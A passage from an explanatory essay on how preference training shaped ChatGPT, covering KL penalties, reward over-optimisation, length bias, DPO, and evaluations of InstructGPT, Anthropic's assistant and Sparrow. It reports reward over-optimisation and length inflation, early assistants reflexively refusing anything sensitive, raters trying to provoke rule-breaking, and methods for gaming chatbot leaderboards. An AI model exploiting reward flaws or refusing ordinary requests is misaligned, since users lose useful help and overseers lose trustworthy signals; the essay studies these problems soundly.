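The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. They measured the distance from GPT-3 itself and raised β as far as 2, a hundred times the usual value. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason for the incomplete recovery is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customer prompts. Unlike training on pretraining text, it does not directly affect how the policy handles a passage from an encyclopaedia.

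The penalty was still useful for its original purpose. People rated the answers highest with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at 0 and 2. In the ChatGPT post, OpenAI named PPO but did not mention mixing in pretraining text, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's training included the pretraining term.

### The solution that training approaches

Leave out the old text for a moment. For a given reward model and a given β, there is then an exact formula for the best possible policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive it. In the notation used here it is

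π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability under the supervised model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
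| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Best policy at β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

For β = 1, the products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the third row. Halving β squares each exponential factor, which gives the best answer a much larger share of the probability.

The policy in the third row has a higher average reward, after subtracting the penalty, than the obvious alternatives. Its average reward is 1.35 and its penalty is 0.32, which leaves 1.03. The supervised model has no penalty, but its average reward is 0.7. Always giving answer C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.2), or 1.61, which leaves 0.39. In general, the average reward minus the penalty equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are the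 same, so no policy can do better than π*.

Without the penalty, the best policy would give C every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. For example, a model optimised against a perfect reward for jokes would still tell the same joke every time. They prefer to read the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence. The supervised model is the starting belief about what to write, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the revised belief.

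The formula also shows that this kind of reinforcement learning can make good answers more frequent only if the supervised model can already produce them. The formula multiplies the supervised model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero before training still has a probability of zero afterwards.

With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a gap of one point in reward would multiply the odds between two answers by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and the policy would nearly collapse on any prompt where the rewards differed much. InstructGPT doesn't behave like that, so the limited length of training probably did as much as the penalty to keep it near the supervised model.

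### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Training maximises the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what trainers would prefer. It therefore favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as those that deserve a high score. Past some point, the score keeps rising while people's actual preference for the answers levels off or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

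Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in their place in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

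They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the model's parameters unchanged but shifts the distribution of answers, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d for the square root of the KL, the gold score followed these curves:

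best-of-n: gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. In both curves, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4, or choosing the best of about 150 answers. The gain falls to 0.75 at a KL of 9 and to zero at 16. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it still fit. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

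Proxies were harder to over-optimise when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL.

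The result for the KL penalty is more of a problem for the InstructGPT recipe. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping it sooner would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend heavily on their settings. The result doesn't contradict InstructGPT's poor ratings at β = 0, since a model trained too long without a penalty can end up far along the part of the curve where the gold score falls.

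Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may score a very long answer highly even though people would find it tiresome. They mention in a footnote that they had seen this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up. Random error in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold score falls rather than levelling off. If the proxy score were the true quality plus noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any increase in the proxy score would be real, so more optimisation would still help.

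Their formula also gives a reason to collect fresh comparisons as the model changes, as OpenAI did when it repeated the process for ChatGPT. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of b d log k. They had not tested this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round.

The experiment's main limitation is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. It therefore measures the difference between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the difference between those labels and what people want. A trainer who picks an answer that looks more careful but isn't introduces this second kind of error, and more labelling of the same kind would not reveal it.

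Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a permitted KL of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

so whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. They derive this for a simplified problem in which the qualities of different answers are independent, then test it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimised by best-of-n and a related reweighting method, so the evidence doesn't directly cover PPO.

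If the rule is right, returns on labelling diminish steeply. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%, and the permitted KL must also double to reach that limit. The rule also implies that a small set of comparisons supports only a small move away from the supervised model.

### Why ChatGPT was wordy

OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive and to over-optimisation of the reward, for which it cited the paper by Gao and colleagues. These causes work together. A mild preference for length in the comparisons becomes part of the reward, and optimisation then produces answers much longer than those the trainers judged.

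OpenAI published no measurements for ChatGPT, but Singhal, Xu and colleagues tested the explanation in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), using an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used three sets of comparisons: human ratings of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on a technical question site (Stack) and artificial preferences about conversations (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. They also ran PPO with the reward model replaced by a length score that was highest at a chosen target.

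| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after ordinary PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over the supervised model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over the supervised model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins over the supervised model, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

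On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, partly because answers there were already near the maximum length. A reward that ignored content did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences.

Language models judged the answers, and Singhal and colleagues caution that such judges may favour length themselves, so the win rates may overstate the improvement. But the last row shows that length alone didn't decide the judgements. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the supervised model was longer on average than the answers from length-only training, yet it won less often. Length-only training also did worse on those two sets without the KL penalty. The researchers suggest that the penalty prevents padding and repetition, so the model has to lengthen its answers with more description. If so, some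 of the improvement from length-only training may have been real, even though that training used no reward learned from preferences.

Researchers tried to stop answers from growing longer during PPO by raising the KL penalty, deducting points for length, leaving long answers out of training and rescaling the reward. Compared with ordinary PPO, answers were usually shorter and the reward was always lower, but the answers were still always longer than the supervised model's. When the WebGPT comparisons were balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Apparently, most of what it had learned from those comparisons was to prefer longer answers.

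Later researchers corrected for length in evaluations and in reward models, and *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises two of the results. Dubois and colleagues (2024) adjusted AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots, for answer length, which raised its agreement with user votes on a public comparison site from 0.94 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues (2024) removed the effect of length from the scores of 33 reward models, which improved their results on a standard test by an average of 3.11 points. GPT-4 also favoured longer answers when used as a judge.

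Some newer reward models favour concise answers instead, at least in mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models chose a correct solution to a school mathematics problem over an incorrect one. DeBERTa, an older type, did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy but only 50% when it was concise. The other four scored between 75% and 85% with concise correct solutions and between 56% and 71% with wordy ones. In *PIKA* (2025), a study of training data for chat models, a reward model scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest answer won 31% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance, and score was mildly correlated with length (0.31).

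But even when reward correlates only mildly with length over ordinary answers, a model trained against that reward can become much wordier. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) applied GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value function with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. The average answer from an 8-billion-parameter model grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a standard chat test. With a version of the reward that takes length into account, the average was 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on the test rose from 77.2 to 92.8. So better answers don't seem to require more words, though developers still have to do something to prevent wordiness.

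### Training on comparisons directly

PPO is cumbersome. To train InstructGPT with it, OpenAI had to run the policy, the supervised model, the reward model and the value function together while continually sampling new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to optimise the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

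Their method, DPO, turns the formula for the best policy around. If π* depends on the reward in a known way, then the reward can be written in terms of π*:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, usually the supervised one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the language model being trained in place of π* gives a loss for each comparison:

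loss = − log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the same loss as the reward model's, except that the scores come from the language model's own probabilities. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The two logarithms differ by log 4, or 1.39, and half of that is 0.69. This corresponds to a 67% chance that a trainer would choose the preferred answer. Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

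In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. These results provide little evidence about longer conversations. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with much simpler and more stable training.

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy doesn't generate new answers during training and nobody judges the kind of answer it has become more likely to give. Removing the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. Aouad and colleagues cite later work by Rafailov and colleagues (2024) that found the same rise and fall in quality with direct methods. The language model's probabilities still contain an implicit reward score, which is still estimated from limited data.

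### Model judges, automatic checkers and what people still do

PPO and DPO can also use AI feedback, in which a language model acts as the judge and compares answers in place of human trainers. Over-optimisation is still a danger, but the model being trained now exploits the judge's errors instead of the trainers'. If the judge favours long answers, as GPT-4 did, replacing people with it will not fix the model's wordiness.

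Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the reward can depend on correctness instead of anyone's impression of it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) combines such a check with a reward for brevity. A program first checks which of several answers to a problem are correct. On easy problems, a correct answer gets a higher reward if it is shorter than the average correct one and a lower reward if it is longer. Because correctness is checked first, a wrong answer can't gain from this rule by being brief. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to write much shorter answers with little loss of accuracy.

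Learning from preferences is still in use in 2026. Aouad and colleagues describe using a learned reward model, either separate or implicit as in DPO, as the typical way to train a model after its first round of training on text. According to Lambert, the leading companies still buy human comparisons to train on, though they don't publish the proportions.

Automatic checkers probably reduce the need for human judgement least in ordinary conversation. It is much easier to write a program that checks a sum than one that checks whether a model should have answered a vague question or asked for clarification.

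## What the training improved, and how we know

A higher reward matters only if people find the answers better. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by asking their contractors to compare how InstructGPT and GPT-3 answered prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. This evaluation and two chatbot experiments that other companies published in 2022 are the best evidence of how OpenAI's method could have affected ChatGPT.

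### InstructGPT against GPT-3

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. Some of that margin came from cases where GPT-3 didn't try to answer the request. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a well-chosen prefix before each request, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71 ± 4%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the prefix cut the gap between the models by nearly half, from 1.73 to 0.90.

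The contractors also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the prefix. The smaller model presumably contains much less knowledge, so this result depends on what customers asked for. More than half of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and the researchers limit their claim to this mix of tasks.

Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

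The gains on specific faults were uneven. On closed tasks, such as summarising a passage, where everything the model needs is in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit popular falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

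InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were prompted to be respectful. Without that instruction the two were about equally toxic, and when prompted to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training seems to have made the model better at following instructions more than it made it less toxic in general. On two tests of social stereotypes, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3.

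### Anthropic's assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 52-billion-parameter model on live conversations, so their work resembles ChatGPT more closely than InstructGPT does. In some conversations, workers asked for help and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

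Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not have people write demonstrations. It started from a model that behaved as if a fixed set of sample conversations preceded every chat, then went straight to reinforcement learning. The workers clearly preferred the result to the starting model. The reward model predicted the workers' choices somewhat more accurately on the first exchange of a conversation, and its accuracy stayed almost constant after that.

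For about five weeks Anthropic retrained the reward model and the assistant roughly weekly, each time using comparisons of the newest assistant's replies. To check that the improvement wasn't due only to more data, the researchers trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the original model, while the other came in equal parts from the original model, replies that a reward model had selected, and the retrained assistants. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. This supports OpenAI's decision to repeat the process for ChatGPT, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of retraining from that of selecting better replies.

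Workers preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution because many of the writers' questions were easy, and the researchers thought they could have found plenty on which people would do better. The workers judging the replies also came from the same pool as those whose choices had trained the assistant.

### Refusal

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a request is harmful, because the most useful answer may be the most dangerous one. Bai and colleagues measured this conflict in reward models. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at predicting which reply was less harmful, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did far worse than chance at predicting which reply was more helpful. Training on both kinds of comparison largely solved this problem for the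 reward model, particularly when the model was large.

Reinforcement learning brought the problem back. Many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn because the model only has to recognise a risky request, while helping requires knowledge and skill. The data made the problem worse because workers had always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, which left few examples of good replies to a user who kept pressing. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests. Its researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

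A refusal rate is a poor measure on its own, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. To judge OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT rejects inappropriate requests, we would also need to know how often it rejected reasonable ones.

### Sparrow's rules and evidence

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to make the judgements more precise. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot for factual questions built on a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. DeepMind divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. A rater received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then reported whether it had. Other raters chose the best of several replies. The reward used to train Sparrow combined predictions of both kinds of judgement.

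Raters agreed more when they judged conversations against specific rules about harm than against a single general rule. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two raters was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether the same conversations broke the general one.

Sparrow could also search the web and show the rater a passage supporting its reply. When it gave evidence, raters judged the reply both plausible and supported by the passage 78% of the time. A supported reply can still be false if the passage is wrong, so some of the researchers checked the facts in 100 ordinary conversations. They rated about 80% of the replies true or mostly true, but noted that a person trying to get a false answer from Sparrow could do so without much difficulty.

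Sparrow broke the rule being tested in 8% of conversations when people deliberately tried to make it do so. Training on preferences alone had made replies much more popular but had also increased rule-breaking, the same conflict Anthropic found. Sparrow did not get better at avoiding stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice, all of which had less training data, partly because DeepMind wanted to spare its raters. Training also increased bias on questions whose correct answer was "I don't know". On a scale where 0 means balanced and 1 means always following the stereotype, the average rose from 0.05 to 0.10, apparently because the model abstained less often.

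### Four possible causes of ChatGPT's success

These experiments make it likely that human feedback improved ChatGPT's answers. They don't show how much of its success came from that feedback, because OpenAI changed the base model, the training data and how people accessed the model in the same release.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Nearest published result |
|---|---|---|
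| A stronger base model | The same further training applied to GPT-3 and to ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model | InstructGPT in three sizes |
| Demonstrations | One base model with a good prompt, then the same model after demonstrations | Contractors rated supervised GPT-3 above prompted GPT-3 |
| Reinforcement learning | The supervised model before and after it | Contractors preferred InstructGPT to supervised GPT-3 73% of the time |
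| The free chat interface | The same model offered to similar people with and without it | None |

OpenAI published none of these comparisons for ChatGPT, though it could presumably have run the first three with models it already had.

For demonstrations, the choice of examples seems to matter more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. These models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prefix, and worse than the model trained on OpenAI's roughly 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections lean towards tasks that a program can mark, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing. ChatGPT's new dialogue demonstrations may have helped conversation in a similar way, but testing this would require a version trained without them.

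The 73% in the table is good evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to InstructGPT's improvement, but such figures shouldn't be used to divide the total gain between training stages. InstructGPT beat prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, slightly less often than it beat the supervised model, even though the contractors rated the supervised model higher than prompted GPT-3. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

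Best-of-n sampling can achieve part of what reinforcement learning does. Sparrow could apply it to eight candidate replies. Glaese and colleagues report how often replies with evidence were plausible and supported, with and without this selection.

| Version of the model | With little or no selection | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 70% | 71% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 76% |
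| After reinforcement learning | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

When each reply was selected from eight candidates, reinforcement learning added only 2 points to the supervised model, which is within the margin of error. Combining reinforcement learning with selection gave the best results on preference and rule-breaking together. But selection makes every reply more expensive to produce, which matters for a free service with millions of users.

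The evidence on base models is indirect. The smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3, so further training can matter more than a hundredfold difference in size. But better training text can also improve a base model, and that comparison doesn't test its effect.

We can learn little about the interface from experiments with paid raters, because raters read whatever the researchers give them and don't decide whether to sign up, pay or come back the next day. OpenAI's customers had been using InstructGPT models since at least January 2022, so the free chat page may well explain much of ChatGPT's sudden popularity. But the model had also changed by November, and we can't tell from the number of users how much was due to the page and how much to the model.

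### When the teachers are also the examiners

InstructGPT learned to produce answers that contractors would prefer, and it was evaluated mainly by whether contractors preferred them. Testing it with a separate group of contractors makes it less likely that the model had only learned the tastes of particular individuals, but doesn't help with faults that most contractors would miss. Training doesn't discourage those faults, and the evaluation can still count answers that contain them as successes.

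Anthropic's workers who compared replies often preferred ones with web addresses that did not work, even though their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. Bai and colleagues had not expected them to check facts. The workers agreed with the company's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. In one test, the reward model scored a fluent but inaccurate account of how American presidential elections work much higher than an admission of ignorance. Researchers had written both answers, which were unlike the language model's usual output, so the example shows a weakness in the reward model but not how common it was.

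The figures for invented content are more convincing because the raters had the source text and were looking for a specific fault. The fact-check of Sparrow is small, but it also tests something other than whether people liked the answer.

Raters' standards can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor sends a prompt to two unnamed models and votes on their answers. They looked only at pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors rated both answers bad in an average of 17.1% of votes over the whole period, and within a pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so changes in who visited the site can't fully explain the rise. Chen and colleagues suggest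 that better models elsewhere had raised people's expectations.

When visitors did pick a winner, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend in 2024. This is reassuring for results such as InstructGPT's 85%, which compare two fixed models. Scores from 1 to 7 and judgements that an answer is acceptable are harder to compare across years. Paid contractors with written instructions may drift less than website visitors, but the study didn't include them.

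### Preference leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, turns visitors' votes into a public ranking using the same Bradley–Terry model that underlies the reward model. Visitors ask their own questions, which avoids one weakness of the 2022 studies. But a high rank is valuable to companies, so developers have a reason to aim for it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few developers privately tested several versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the highest score would be about two standard deviations too high on average.

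Developers also receive data from the site that they can use for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. In an experiment, training on a modest amount of this data raised a model's score on a test with similar prompts by up to 112% of its earlier score. The model may have become somewhat better at answering visitors' questions, but the experiment doesn't show that it would answer other people's questions better.

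Dishonest votes are another danger. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, added manipulated votes and entries to a saved set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. A model's rank depends on its rivals' scores, so a cheat can raise a favoured model's rank by voting against its rivals in contests that don't include it. A cheat can also enter copies of a model that usually loses to the favourite but often beats the favourite's rivals, or write every prompt in a language in which the favourite excels. Each method could lift some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination could lift one by up to 45. Moving up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes. Fleisig and colleagues did not attack the live site or claim that anyone else had.

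Honest votes have limits too. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference voting favours answers that seem helpful and only weakly tests whether they are correct, honest or safe. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that these leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users. That is too strong as a general claim, because visitors can run the code they ask for and can spot mistakes in subjects they know. It is more plausible for questions whose answers they can't check. The French government runs a similar site, whose developers call its rankings indicative rather than definitive in *compar:IA* (2026).

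### Wider use of skills, narrower range of answers

Preference training can improve a model's performance on tasks that are almost absent from the training data. InstructGPT could follow many instructions about code and in languages other than English, though Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often. They compared it with GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't show whether demonstrations or reinforcement learning caused the improvement.

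Bai and colleagues took models already trained to write Python programs and gave them reinforcement learning on ordinary conversation, with hardly any code. The larger models then solved more programming problems, and the smaller ones solved fewer. The gains were modest, and putting a few examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better. The training probably made an existing skill easier to use rather than teaching a new one.

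The same training usually makes a model's answers more alike. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that reinforcement learning from preferences consistently produces less variety in wording and ideas than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning need not reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can start out with too little variety or too much, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to the variety in the training examples.

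*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains the loss of variety with a choice between two synonyms. Suppose that 60% of people prefer "begin" to "start" in a sentence, and the supervised model uses each word half the time. The fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. By the formula for the best policy, a model trained with β = 1 would write "begin" 60% of the time, as often as people prefer it. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the odds of 1.5 to 1 to the tenth power, and the model would write "begin" 98% of the time.

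A chatbot's lack of variety can affect what people produce with its help. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Anderson and colleagues in which users who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas that were less distinct from one another. But it also cites work by Shypula and colleagues (2025), who counted only high-quality answers and found more variety in models trained on preferences than in models without that training. This is presumably because much of the variety in the other models' answers comes from poor ones.

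Less variety could also hurt on hard problems, where it helps to try several approaches, but Bai and colleagues did not find this in their programming test. Their largest model still solved more problems than the same model without feedback training when each had up to 100 attempts, with sampling randomness tuned separately for each.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that ratings of individual answers can't detect a loss of variety, because each answer may be good by itself. If a chatbot suggests the same pleasant name to a thousand people opening a café, every one of them may rate the suggestion highly. Someone would have to compare the answers to notice the repetition.

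## Follow-up questions and clarifying questions

People rarely tell a chatbot everything it needs in one message, so the model has to use earlier turns, for example to connect "make it shorter" to the letter it wrote two messages ago. It also has to revise an answer when the user adds new information, such as that one guest can't eat nuts after asking for a dinner menu. When a request is too unclear to answer well, it has to ask a question. When OpenAI said that ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, it mainly meant that the model could use earlier turns. It admitted that the model was poor at asking clarifying questions. How a model responds when a user objects to its answer is a separate problem, covered in a later section.

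A model can be good at one of these skills and bad at another. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on simulated 50-turn conversations in which a user asked for everyday help and also gave style instructions, such as avoiding pronouns. When a model had to follow one instruction throughout, its accuracy fell by an average of 26% by the last turn. When a new instruction replaced the old one every five or ten turns, accuracy returned to about its starting level at each change, then declined again, often faster than before. So the models could switch to a new instruction, but they followed it less reliably as the conversation went on. Accuracy fell most, by 63%, when instructions accumulated.

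### What the sample about code shows

In OpenAI's sample, the user's Go code starts a background task and waits for its error to arrive through a channel, which passes values between parts of a program. ChatGPT's opening questions were useful because they led the user to report that the error never surfaces, but its diagnosis of an unclosed channel was wrong.

A likelier fault was visible in the first message. This kind of channel can't store a value, so the background task can't send its error until the main function is ready to receive it, which happens only after another job, `worker`, has finished. The statement that would signal `worker` to stop runs only after the error is sent. If `worker` runs until something stops it, the background task and the main function wait forever and the error is never received. Giving the channel room for one value would fix this.

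The code in the sample doesn't show how `worker` behaves, so ChatGPT could usefully have asked whether it stops by itself. Instead, it ended with a general request for more details about what happens when the code runs. A clarifying question is worth asking only if the answer could change the reply, and finding such a question can take as much understanding as solving the problem.

### Why a question loses to an answer

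OpenAI's rankings and rewards covered one message at a time, so they did not include the benefit of asking a question, which comes after the user has replied and the model has answered again.

Suppose 60% of users who ask for a biscuit recipe want the soft American kind and 40% want the crisp British kind. The model can give an American recipe at once or ask which kind the user means. If the right recipe scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and 0.1 is deducted when the user has to answer a question, then guessing scores 0.6 on average and asking scores 0.9.

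Suppose that trainers compare the two replies without seeing what comes next, that each trainer has one kind of biscuit in mind, and that the supervised model was equally likely to give either reply. The 60% of trainers who are thinking of American biscuits choose the recipe, and the other 40% choose the question. As with the synonyms "begin" and "start", a 60% preference is enough for the best policy at β = 0.1 to give the recipe 98% of the time. The question, which serves users better, falls from 50% of replies to 2%.

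In practice the bias against questions could be larger, because a trainer who doesn't notice the ambiguity has no reason to choose the question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this way of collecting preferences is why chatbots seldom ask clarifying questions. Demonstrations could have the same effect if trainers rarely wrote questions in the assistant's turns.

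After a wrong guess, though, the user can reply that they meant the British kind. If having to read the wrong recipe and correct the model lowers the value of the answer by 0.3, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.88, which is nearly as good as asking. But if the model recovers from a wrong start only half the time, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.74. So the value of asking depends heavily on how well the model can revise.

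### When a request arrives in pieces

Models are bad at revising their answers. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. One is a school mathematics problem that asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. If the melting rate comes last, a model that answers too early will say three hours and then have to correct its answer.

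Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations on six tasks: writing code, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Average performance fell from about 90% when the models received the complete instruction to 65% when they received it in pieces. The fall is more striking because the models often had several attempts at the tasks with right and wrong answers, where a conversation ended in success as soon as the model answered correctly.

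The abstract gives a drop of 39%, but a fall of 25 points, from 90% to 65%, is a relative loss of only 28%. The 39% averages the relative losses for each task and model, which gives a lot of weight to tasks where scores were already low. For instance, GPT-4.1 fell 13 points on summaries, from 26.5 to 13.3, and lost half its score. On mathematics it fell 21 points, from 91.7 to 70.7, a loss of 23%. The 90% is best read as a rough figure for good models on well-defined tasks. It can't be a plain average over all six tasks, because even strong models given complete instructions scored far lower on two of them.

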